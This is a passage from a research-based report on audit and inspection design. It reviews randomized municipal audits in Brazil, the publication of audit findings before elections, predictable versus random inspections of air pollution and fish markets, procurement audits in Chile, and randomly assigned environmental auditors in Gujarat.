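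The researchers found a clear fall even when they counted only irregularities that are hard to conceal, such as using a restricted type of bidding for a purchase too large to qualify. This suggests that officials had not just become better at hiding corruption. The researchers also looked for signs that officials had moved theft elsewhere or delayed it, but found no change in federal transfers or in the level and mix of municipal spending, either during the experiment or in the following year. Officials could still have moved theft to state funds, which CGU does not audit.

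Raising the risk of being audited required 24 more audits than usual, at about $50,000 each, or $1.2 million. The amount of money involved in corrupt purchases fell by about $60 million. Even if only a tenth of that would have been lost, the saving was $6 million, five times the cost of the extra audits. The calculation leaves out any theft that officials moved or postponed.

### Comparing the two effects

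A fall from 32% to 17% of purchases is a reduction of nearly half, while a past audit reduced corruption by only 8%. The main reason for the gap is probably that a past audit raises the perceived risk much less than CGU's letter did. A past audit leaves the official odds unchanged once the waiting period is over, and in the example above, an audited mayor's estimate of the risk is about 5 points higher than an unaudited mayor's. CGU's letter announced an increase of 20 points.

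Avis and colleagues used their model to simulate a 10-point rise in the chance of an audit during a term, roughly doubling that chance. Simulated corruption fell by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors. If the effect is proportional, a 20-point rise would reduce corruption by about 19% to 29%. This is compatible with Zamboni and Litschig's confidence interval for purchases, which corresponds to a reduction of between 16% and 78%. The simulation's results depend heavily on how firm the mayors' initial beliefs are, which Avis and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

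The threat of an audit also affects more places per visit than a past audit, which changes conduct mainly in the place that had it. The special lottery put pressure on 120 municipalities with 30 visits.

### Side effects

Some of the effects beyond the audited town were beneficial. Avis and colleagues found that audits deterred corruption in nearby municipalities with local media. For each audited neighbour, corruption fell by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. It also fell slightly, by 0.4% per audit, when fellow mayors from the same party in the same state were audited.

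Counting the effect on neighbours raises the estimated saving from R$355,000 to R$567,000 per municipality per year, or about $178,000 according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. Both estimates assume that the money lost falls in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, which may not be true.

The evidence on health is less encouraging. Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros (2016), in *Is Corruption Good for Your Health?*, studied federal health transfers before and after the programme began. Seabra summarises their main result as a fall of more than half in corrupt practices. But they also found that municipalities spent less of the money and that measures of hospital beds and immunisation coverage worsened. Officials may have lost interest in buying things once they could no longer take a cut, or they may have feared punishment for honest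 mistakes.

The study compares periods, not municipalities assigned by lottery, so other changes around 2003 could have affected these trends. Zamboni and Litschig did use a lottery, and found no drop in municipal spending when the audit risk rose. But their experiment lasted only a year, and officials had already been subject to audits for six years, so it cannot show what happened when the programme was new.

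The audits seem to have helped businesses. Colonnelli and Prem (2022), in *Corruption and Firms*, used the random draws to show that local economic activity grew after an audit, mostly in sectors that depend on dealings with government. They argue that corruption had been keeping some firms out of the market.

Audits may have reduced public trust in CGU. Seabra cites a 2024 study by Barbabela, who combined survey data with official audit records. She found that CGU was no better protected than the governments it audited from the loss of trust that corruption causes. One possible reason is that politicians respond to bad findings by discrediting the auditors.

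### Whether a low probability is enough

Evidence from Brazil's programme does not support the hope that a small number of unpredictable audits will keep everyone honest. When municipalities faced an annual audit risk of about 5%, auditors found corruption in almost a third of the purchases they checked. Avis and colleagues estimated from a random sample of audit reports that 30% of the audited funds had been diverted. Zamboni and Litschig's experiment suggests that raising the risk to 25% would have prevented about half of the corrupt purchases.

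The 8% effect of a past audit does not show that a low probability of audit is enough either, because both groups in that comparison faced the same odds.

A 5% risk of an audit may still be much better than none, but the ordinary lottery has no control group, so it can't be used to measure how much better. Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros come closest to measuring the difference, but their large estimate may include the effects of the new agency and its joint operations with the police.

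The annual figure also understates the chance that spending would be audited. At 5% a year, spending that auditors could examine for two to four years had roughly a 10% to 19% chance of an audit, ignoring the waiting period after a visit. An audit that looked only at current conduct would lose this advantage. Brazil also had prosecutors and police ready to act on the reports, but audits led to noticeably more legal action only in places with a judicial district. A programme that copied the 5% rate but neither examined past spending nor had authorities ready to act would probably deter less than Brazil's did.

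## Publishing audit findings before elections: Brazil, Puerto Rico and Mexico

In the model that Avis and colleagues fitted, fear of the courts explained most of the deterrent effect of Brazil's audits, and fear of voters explained much less. Most mayors reached election day without an audit of their term, so the average mayor had little reason to fear losing votes over one. But a report that did come out in time could decide the mayor's election.

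### Brazilian mayors in the 2004 election

Brazil held municipal elections in October 2004, about a year and a half after the first audit lottery, so chance determined which voters saw a report on their mayor before they voted. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan compared 205 mayors whose reports came out before the election with 168 whose reports came out afterwards. All 373 were first-term mayors eligible for re-election. The later audits showed how corrupt the second group had been, but too late to inform their voters. Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare mayors with equally bad records, only some of whom the auditors had exposed before the election.

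The economists measured corruption by counting violations, meaning cases of rigged purchasing, diverted money or inflated prices. The municipality of São Francisco do Conde paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and gave the mayor an apartment worth R$600,000. The economists counted all this as one violation. The average mayor had 1.7 violations, and about a quarter had none.

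On average, publishing an audit report before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this average combines good reports with bad ones. Among mayors whose reports came out before the election, 53% of those with no violations won re-election, compared with about 20% of those with three. Among mayors whose reports came out after the election, the rate was close to 40% almost regardless of the number of violations.

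Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate of the effect, in percentage points, is:

change in the chance of re-election = 6.8 − 7.0 × v

where v is the number of violations in the report. Two violations cost a mayor about 7 points and three cost about 14, while a report with one made almost no difference. Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor was about as corrupt as most, and to have changed their minds only when a report showed otherwise.

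The estimate of 7 points per violation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 1. It leaves out 11 mayors with more than five violations, and including them reduces the estimate to 3.8 points, which is not statistically significant. However, a curve fitted to all 373 mayors shows a fall of 17.7 points at three violations (p = 0.03), so the finding does not depend entirely on excluding those 11.

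Local radio made a large difference to the effect of publishing an audit report before the vote. The table shows the estimated change in a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points.

| Municipality | No violations | Three violations |
|---|---|---|
| One local AM radio station | +17 | −16 |
| No local AM radio station | −6 (not significant) | −4 |

Both effects in the first row are significant only at the 10% level. Radio stations were not assigned by lottery, so the municipalities that had one, only 27% of the total, may differ from the others in ways that affect how people vote. Ferraz and Finan still found the result for radio after allowing the effect of a report to vary with literacy, income, inequality and several other characteristics. Newspapers and television ownership made no detectable difference, probably because few people in small towns read a newspaper and television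 carried little local news.

Candidates spread the findings too. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, where auditors had found a lot of corruption, the mayor's challenger publicised the report with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the audit agency. Mayors with good reports also used them in their campaigns.

### Puerto Rico's scheduled reports

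The Brazilian comparison shows how voters treated mayors after an audit, while evidence from Puerto Rico shows how mayors behaved when they could anticipate a report. Puerto Rico's comptroller audits all 78 municipalities in an order that dates from the 1950s, then repeats the cycle, and announces the findings to the press. Mayors serve four-year terms and have no term limits. Because the audit schedule does not follow the election calendar, some reports appear shortly before an election and others after it. The order is not random, but neither the mayors nor the comptroller chooses a municipality's place in it.

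Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose audit results came out before an election. Mayors there were also re-elected more often, but by the next audit their municipalities were as corrupt as the rest. The economists conclude that the audits helped voters choose "responsive but corruptible politicians".

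This can happen if some mayors are always honest, while others steal unless voters will hear about it before the next election. When a report is due before the election, both kinds behave well and get good reports. Voters take these as a sign of honesty and re-elect them. In the next term, the report may be due only after the election, so the second kind of mayor can steal while still benefiting from the reputation earned in the first.

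This seems to conflict with the finding that Brazilian municipalities with a past audit had 8% less corruption than those without one, but the studies made different comparisons. Every municipality in Puerto Rico gets audited, so Bobonis and colleagues compared well-timed reports with badly timed ones. Puerto Rican mayors also know the schedule, so they learn less about future risk from an audit than Brazilian mayors did.

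### Leaflets in Mexico

Mexican mayors could not stand for re-election until 2018, so voters who disliked an audit report could punish only the mayor's party. The federal audit office (ASF) produced the reports, which covered a fund that pays for water, sewage, roads and other basic infrastructure in poor areas.

For *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (2015), Chong, De La O and colleagues turned these reports into leaflets and distributed them in 12 recently audited municipalities in three states, about a week before the 2009 municipal elections. In 150 randomly chosen voting precincts, every household was supposed to receive a leaflet with a pie chart showing the share of the fund that the mayor had spent corruptly. That share ranged from 1% in Comalcalco to 100% in Tlajomulco de Zúñiga. Another 300 precincts received leaflets with other facts about the fund,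 such as how much of it the mayor had spent in poor areas, and 1,910 precincts received nothing.

The table shows the effect of the corruption leaflets compared with the other leaflets, in percentage points of registered voters.

| Share of the fund spent corruptly | Turnout | Votes for the mayor's party | Votes for challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All municipalities | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Up to a third | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
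| One to two thirds | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Over two thirds | −7.0 | −2.6 | −4.5 |

The mayor's party lost some votes because of the leaflets, but its challengers together lost twice as many. The average fall in turnout was modest, given that turnout was 52% in the precincts that received the other leaflets. The effect was much larger where the leaflets reported the most corruption, but only two of the municipalities were in that group. The effect also varied irregularly across the three levels of reported corruption, so it is risky to predict a leaflet's effect from the amount of corruption it reports.

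Chong and colleagues suggest that voters who learned about the corruption gave up on politicians in general. Someone who thinks the challenger is just as corrupt has little reason to vote for them. Challengers lost more votes where their candidates had served in the state legislature, one of the least respected jobs in Mexican politics.

### Local stations in Mexico

Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020), in *Publicizing Malfeasance*, studied the same kind of audit report as it reached people through ordinary radio and television. The ASF presents its reports every February, and Mexican states hold municipal elections in different years, so some reports came out before an election and others came too late. The researchers combined this difference in timing with differences in how many stations neighbouring precincts in the same municipality receive, which often vary because of antenna power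 or hills that block the signal.

Where a report found no unauthorised spending, each additional local station raised the vote share of the mayor's party by up to 0.6 percentage points. Where the mayor was in the worst quarter for spending the fund on projects that did not help the poor, each additional local station lowered it by about 1 percentage point. Stations based in other municipalities had no such effect. They also seem to have drawn audiences away from local news, since local stations had no significant effect in precincts that received 20 or more outside stations.

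An effect of 1 point is small, but the average precinct in this mostly urban sample received 18 local stations. Multiplying the two figures would be a mistake, because the first station to report a scandal probably matters more than the eighteenth. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Revealing Malfeasance*, the 2014 version of the study by Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder, estimated that diverting money from the poor lost the party around 2 points per station. It also found that the party was still losing a similar share of the vote at the following election.

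Unlike the leaflets, audit reports released through the usual channels had no systematic effect on turnout. Local media coverage seems to have moved votes between parties without discouraging people from voting.

### Six coordinated trials

A striking result from one election may not hold elsewhere, and journals are more likely to publish it than a study that finds no effect. To address both problems, a network of political scientists jointly planned a set of similar trials, called Metaketa I, and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on six trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. A seventh, planned for India, did not take place.

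Within two months of an election, each team used leaflets, text messages or videos to give randomly chosen voters facts about the politicians in office. The Brazilian team, for example, told voters whether an auditor had rejected the mayor's accounts. The information in Mexico and in one of the Ugandan trials also came from audits. The other trials covered matters such as legislators' attendance or the quality of public services.

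Most teams asked voters beforehand what they thought of the politician's performance, so they could separate good news, which was better than the voter expected, from bad news. The estimated effect on support for the politician was +0.6 percentage points for good news (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2) and +0.4 points for bad news (−2.8 to 3.5). Neither is distinguishable from zero, and the trials found no overall effect on turnout. None of the six trials on its own found a significant effect on how people voted.

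The results do not rule out small effects. The trials could reliably detect a change in the votes of about 5 people in 100, and bad news might still have reduced support for politicians by up to 2.8 percentage points. But voters had much to learn, since their beliefs about politicians were almost unrelated to the politicians' actual performance, with a correlation of about 0.05.

### Why the trials and the Brazilian election differ

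The results conflict partly because the trials measured how many voters changed their minds, while Ferraz and Finan's main results are about how many mayors lost their jobs. In a close race, a few voters can decide the outcome. Ferraz and Finan estimate that each extra violation reduced the margin of victory by 3.4 points for mayors who ran again. Each voter who switches from the mayor to the runner-up changes the margin by two votes, so a 3.4-point drop would require only about 1.7% of voters to switch. The trials cannot rule out an effect of that size.

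The Brazilian estimates might also be too high. They come from one election, and their confidence intervals are wide.

A third explanation is that voters in the trials received the information privately, while Brazil's audit reports became public news. Someone who reads a leaflet doesn't know whether the neighbours have read it, and may not want to waste a vote on a challenger nobody else will support. People who hear the news on the radio know that others have heard it too. Larreguy and colleagues found larger effects from local media than earlier researchers had found from leaflets. They suggest that mass media may work better because they reach many voters at once, shape the debate and help people coordinate.

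Arias, Balán and colleagues, in *Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability* (2019), analyse the Mexican trial from Metaketa I separately and find some evidence that voters coordinate. They found that information about misuse of public money increased support for the parties in power, although Dunning and colleagues found no significant effect on votes in the same trial. Arias and his co-authors argue that voters can think better of the party in power after hearing such news, presumably because they had expected worse, but that those in a closely connected network can still unite behind a cleaner challenger. If they are right, the effect of a report depends on both what voters think of the mayor and what they expect each other to do.

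Public delivery is the most convincing of these explanations because it also fits the contrast between leaflets and local stations within Mexico. But that contrast comes from different studies of different elections. The leaflets also arrived after party campaigning had legally ended, so challengers could not use the findings as the challenger in Viçosa did.

### When publication changed behaviour

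Publication worked best when it reached people with the power to punish the officials audited. In a separate study of Brazil's audits, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not. Second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors in experience and other ways, so re-election may not explain the whole gap. People also need an acceptable alternative before they can use their power to punish. The Mexican voters who received leaflets could have voted for another party, but many apparently saw no point. Similarly, a customer who reads an unfavorable audit of an AI company may have no better supplier.

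People also have to hear the findings from a source they trust. Larreguy and colleagues cite a Mexican survey in which 83% of respondents said they learned about the misuse of public money from the media, and 61% considered that information reliable. Only a quarter could name any public audit institution, and of those, 1.4% identified the ASF as the main one responsible. A report that depended on the auditor's reputation would have persuaded few people. However, none of these studies varied trust separately from audience size, so the evidence that a channel must reach many people is stronger than the evidence that they must trust it.

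Findings had more effect when they differed from what people expected. Chong and colleagues surveyed 750 voters after the election and found that leaflets reporting low or moderate corruption did not change opinions of the municipal government. Where leaflets reported that more than two-thirds of the money had been misspent, the share of voters who called the government dishonest rose by 36 points (the average share in the comparison precincts was 45%). Good findings can also be surprising, and honest Brazilian mayors benefited when local radio reported their clean audits. An auditor who publishes only failures gives up this benefit. In the Metaketa trials, however, hardly any votes changed, even though much of the information contradicted voters' beliefs.

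Finally, auditors have to publish their findings before a decision, though not necessarily at the last minute. In Brazil, reports published just before the election had no clearly different effect from earlier ones, and an early report gives journalists and challengers time to use it. The Puerto Rican results suggest that one well-timed report is not enough for lasting reform. If officials behave well only when voters are about to read the findings, auditors have to publish a new report before every election.

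## Predictable, random and targeted inspections

Puerto Rican mayors were less corrupt when an audit report was scheduled to come out before an election. Air pollution in parts of the United States also varies with a monitoring schedule, which repeats every six days rather than every several years.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a network of ground monitors to judge whether counties meet national limits on particles in the air. Many monitors rely on filters that staff have to collect and take to a laboratory, so running a site every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for running it every sixth day. The EPA therefore lets many sites run every sixth day, and each year it publishes the following year's dates. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money.

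To measure pollution on the other five days, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and records how much sunlight the particles in the air block. The readings covered the areas around 1,193 one-day-in-six sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and 1.6% lower on the monitored day, a drop about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

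Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, and Zou's checks support the explanation that people cut pollution on monitored days. He found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. When a site left the EPA's network, the gap there closed. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and barely changed on the others, so people had been reducing it on monitored days rather than moving it to the other five.

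The 1.6% gap is an average that includes many places at no risk of penalties. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the level had been far below. Local governments may have contributed to the gap, since they share the penalties and see the previous month's readings, which factories usually don't. Zou found that they used one tactic, which was to issue more air-quality warnings asking residents to drive less. They were about 10% more likely to issue these on monitored days, but that accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied. Gaps were also larger in counties with many wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production between days, but he had no direct evidence that officials asked them to.

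At sites that ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. This is encouraging because regulators often use the more frequent schedules in dirtier places, where there is more reason to cheat. But Zou did find a response at every-third-day sites far from any daily monitor. Random dates would be harder to exploit, though field staff need notice and local officials might pass the dates on. Continuous automatic monitors would avoid the problem, provided that nobody switches them off to avoid recording high pollution. In *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspect monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

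### Illegal fish in Chile

Unlike Zou, who studied the EPA's existing schedule, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomized the inspection schedule itself in *Slippery Fish*. Chile bans the fishing and sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Most consumers buy hake at open-air markets, where vendors travel in groups and set up in different neighbourhoods on different days. The researchers randomly picked 83 of 106 such groups, and the fisheries agency, Sernapesca, sent inspectors to them in September 2015. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

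The researchers also randomized whether the visits came at the same times each week or on varying days, and whether a group got one or two visits a week. In other randomly chosen areas, some of which also had inspections, Sernapesca used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers to respect the ban. To measure sales, the researchers sent mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, like the typical customer, who asked for hake even when none was on display.

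| Treatment | Change in availability of hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on an unpredictable schedule | −19 | $4.51 |
| Inspections on a predictable schedule | −6 | $13.11 |
| Inspections once a week | −16 | $4.13 |
| Inspections twice a week | −7 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign | −13 | $4.98 |

Hake became 36 points less available even in markets with no treatment, so the table gives the additional fall in treated markets. Only the effect of unpredictable inspections is significant at the 5% level, and it is significantly larger than the effect of predictable ones (p = 0.04). Unpredictable inspections cost 10% more to run, because Sernapesca had to keep staff on call, but they saved about three times as many fish.

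Vendors who could predict the inspections seem to have sold their hake elsewhere. The same vendor was more likely to offer it at markets and on weekdays without inspections. But Sernapesca chose which of a group's markets to visit, so this part of the evidence is not randomized.

Other vendors learned to hide their sales from inspectors. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors seldom fined anyone for it. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake, and many vendors assured the mystery shoppers that it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. Inspections reduced the availability of fresh hake on open display by 18 percentage points.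 They reduced the availability of hake in any form by only 13 points, and that estimate is not statistically significant. An evaluation based on what inspectors could see would have overstated the programme's effect.

In the deterrence condition, each visit raises a vendor's estimate of p, the chance of another visit, but may lower d, the chance that the inspector finds the fish. Suppose one more visit raises the perceived p from 0.3 to 0.4, but a better hiding place cuts d from 0.9 to 0.5. The chance of a fine then falls from 27% to 20%, so the extra visit has made selling safer for the vendor.

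Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think this is why two visits a week achieved less than one. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and in their own model more frequent visits work better in the long run, once vendors have learned all the tricks they can. Zou's results also support more frequent checks. However, checks reveal more to vendors, who learn from each visit which coolers the inspectors open, than to counties, which learn nothing similar from another day of air sampling.

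The campaign reduced sales about as much as the average inspection programme did, and vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any fish, since they had no reason to hide it from potential buyers. Combining the campaign with inspections worked no better than either alone. The Chilean government expanded the campaign the following year and ran similar ones for three other species. Such campaigns work only where buyers care about the offence and can recognise it, and recognising it is easier with fish on a counter than with a factory's emissions.

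### Why a longer checklist can discourage auctions

Auditees can adapt to the content of a check as well as its timing. Public agencies in Chile buy most goods and services either by auction, in which any qualified firm can bid, or by direct contract with a supplier of their choice. A direct contract requires a justification, such as an emergency. By 2011 the government was encouraging agencies to hold more auctions, but Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that audits led agencies to hold fewer.

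Chile's national audit office, the comptroller, used a secret score based on size and complexity to help decide which agencies to audit. Agencies just above a cutoff in this score were similar to those just below it but 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. Economists who compared the two groups found that crossing the cutoff lowered the share of spending through auctions by 7 to 9 percentage points and raised the share through direct contracts by almost as much. More than half of the additional direct contracting relied on the emergency justification, which the comptroller's staff considered the easiest to abuse.

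If the extra audits caused all of this, a single audit would have cut an agency's auction share by 38 to 49 points. That seems too large, and the estimate is very imprecise, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

To see what happened during an audit, the comptroller ran additional ones in 2015 and recorded every check on 105 contracts. The averages were:

| Per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
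|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

In both columns, auditors found about 9 infractions per 100 checks. Officials who held auctions were no more careless at each step, but they took more steps that auditors could check. If each of n checks has the same chance e of finding a mistake, the expected number of findings is n × e, so an official who is equally careful either way can expect about two and a half times as many findings from an auction. The difference in the number of checks hardly changed when the economists adjusted for the size and type of purchase, and about 90% of it came from checks on how the agency had awarded the contract.

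In a survey of 213 procurement officers, fewer than 20% thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely after such findings. But 66% thought a reprimand from their supervisor was very likely, and 73% rated the overall consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary for a year. Direct contracts already took less work, and after an audit they also looked safer.

The most important thing to check about a direct contract is whether the agency had a good reason to avoid an auction. A step-by-step procedural checklist gives that question little weight, even though an unjustified direct contract may do more harm than several clerical errors in an auction. Similarly, if auditors looked only for faults in the safety tests that an AI company had documented, the company could improve its audit results by documenting fewer tests.

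Auctions are a poor choice in a real emergency or for a small purchase, and some research finds that officials in well-run states buy better when they have more discretion. But most of the contracts that moved away from auctions were larger than average, and agencies turned mainly to direct contracts that needed only one quote. New suppliers and those from other regions won less often. Prices rose by 10% to 15%, but the economists compared them only for standardised goods whose purchasing had shifted the most.

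Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Check a random sample of the steps in an auction, so that both procedures face the same number of checks.
- Examine the justification for each direct contract in more depth.
- Audit direct contracts more often, or agencies that use a lot of them.
- Penalise minor mistakes in auctions less, and overuse of direct contracts more.

The first of these would let some infractions in auctions go unnoticed. The comptroller would have to accept fewer findings, which may be hard for an agency that measures its success by how many it makes.

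### Random visits to factories in Gujarat

In the fish markets, inspectors came at random times. An inspectorate also has to decide whom to visit, and the evidence there is less favourable to random selection. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they also ran a separate experiment on private auditors. According to J-PAL's summary, they randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 was certain to get one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, an average of about three visits a year.

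The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants' compliance improved only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one inspection a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Random visits therefore went largely to plants the regulator had seen little reason to inspect. In a model the economists fitted to the experiment, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

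The threefold difference comes from simulations. The experiment added random visits to a programme that already targeted the worst plants, and did not test replacing targeted visits with random ones. It also raised only the probability of an audit. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its power but lacked the resources to penalise every violation, so extra visits to moderate polluters might have achieved little in any case.

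### Choosing between chance and judgement

The case for risk-based selection is strongest when a few auditees do most of the harm and the inspectors know roughly who they are. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator's choices were far better than random selection, even though it had poor information about emissions. Targeting by past record can also improve conduct between visits. The economist Gowrisankaran describes how the EPA labels repeat offenders under its air pollution rules "high priority violators" and subjects them to more scrutiny and heavier penalties, so a plant with a clean record has a reason to keep it.

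Targeted inspections lack a lottery's unpredictability and resistance to bribes. An auditee that learns which signs attract inspectors can remove those signs without fixing the problem. Inspectors also learn nothing about the places they never visit, so a mistaken belief about which ones follow the rules can last for years.

A lottery can spread inspectors too thinly. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, suppose a vendor stops selling hake at a market only if the daily chance of an inspection there is at least 30%. If an agency has enough inspectors for the chances at two markets to total 40%, giving each market 20% deters nobody. It does better to put all 40% into one market and leave the other uninspected. Once the total reaches 60%, an even split deters sales at both. Heavier fines lower the 30% threshold, so an agency with strong sanctions can spread its visits more widely and still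 deter sales.

Targeted inspections keep most of their advantages when their timing is unpredictable. A regulator can visit the worst plants ten times a year without telling them the dates. The Chilean fish trial supports random timing and the Gujarat trial supports informed selection of plants, so the two results are compatible.

Mixed schemes also leave part of the selection to chance. A regulator with 1,000 plants and 300 inspections a year might inspect the 240 plants with the highest risk scores and draw the other 60 by lottery from the remaining 760. Each of those 760 then has about an 8% chance of a visit. If inspectors find serious violations at 6 of the 60 plants drawn by lottery, the regulator can estimate that about 76 of the 760 have them, although with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 35 to 150. If random visits find violations almost as often as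 targeted ones, the risk score does little to identify the plants that have them.

Regulators can also use results from random inspections to improve targeting. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, assigned some of its inspections at random, and a 2017 conference paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that these inspections reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9% over the following five years. The researchers then used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, which is not necessarily where injuries are most common. They estimated that targeting inspections this way could have prevented 66% more injuries at inspected sites, at no extra cost and without weakening deterrence at other workplaces.

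Chile's comptroller used a different mixed scheme in 2011 and 2012. It audited many of the agencies it considered high-risk, whatever their size, and chose medium-risk agencies partly by a secret score. It also audited a few low-risk agencies so that none could assume it would escape an audit. The comptroller changed the weights in the score every year and never published them. Secrecy made the score hard to game but also kept outsiders from testing the selection for bias, which they could do with Brazil's public draws.

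## Auditors assigned by lot in Gujarat and Italy

The audit schemes described so far randomized whom the auditors visited, or when. Reformers in Gujarat and Italy randomized who did the auditing, because auditees there had been choosing and paying their own auditors (the auditee-pays model). An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, the economists behind the Gujarat experiment, wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked differently.

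### A market for clean reports

A 1996 court order made yearly environmental audits compulsory for highly polluting plants in Gujarat. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. In terms of the deterrence condition, these plants were already almost certain to be audited, but an audit was unlikely to expose a violation.

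The court had foreseen some conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but plants still chose and paid their auditors.

Before the experiment, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for $200 to $300 (at about 50 rupees to the dollar), and plants in the control group paid about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report for one of the experiment's funders, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues add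 that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or left the business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The regulator only skimmed the reports because it did not believe them. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but lost.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them in textiles. A random draw put 233 in the treatment group and left 240 under the ordinary system. For the treatment plants, the researchers and the regulator changed the audits in four ways during 2009 and 2010:

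1. **Assignment.** At the start of each year, the researchers drew auditors by lot from the certified firms that wanted to take part. The plant had to use the auditor it was given.
2. **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** A back-check is a second, independent measurement of something an auditor has already reported, made to test the auditor. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
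4. **An accuracy bonus, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average stayed at $900.

To rank the auditors, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all the pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the gaps separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A perfect match scores 0, and an auditor who reports too little pollution gets a negative score. The formula has a weakness: positive and negative gaps cancel out, so an auditor could make up for understating one pollutant by overstating another.

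### How the false readings came to light

The limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

Such bunching is suspicious but does not prove fraud. Plants might have been spending just enough on cleaner smoke to meet the limit, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, back-checks of the same plants would have bunched in the same range. But only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit.

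The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some auditors apparently overstated the pollution of clean plants, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one.

Another innocent explanation is that plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their cleaning equipment that day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. This could account for some of the difference in pollution levels, but not for why so many audit readings landed just below the limit. Plants in the treatment group also had a stronger reason to clean up for the visit, because their auditors were more likely to report what they measured. Yet the difference between audits and back-checks was much smaller in those plants, as the table shows.

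| Measure | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, so the plants that did file might have differed between the groups. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated reduction was still 19 points.

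### The dirtiest plants cut most

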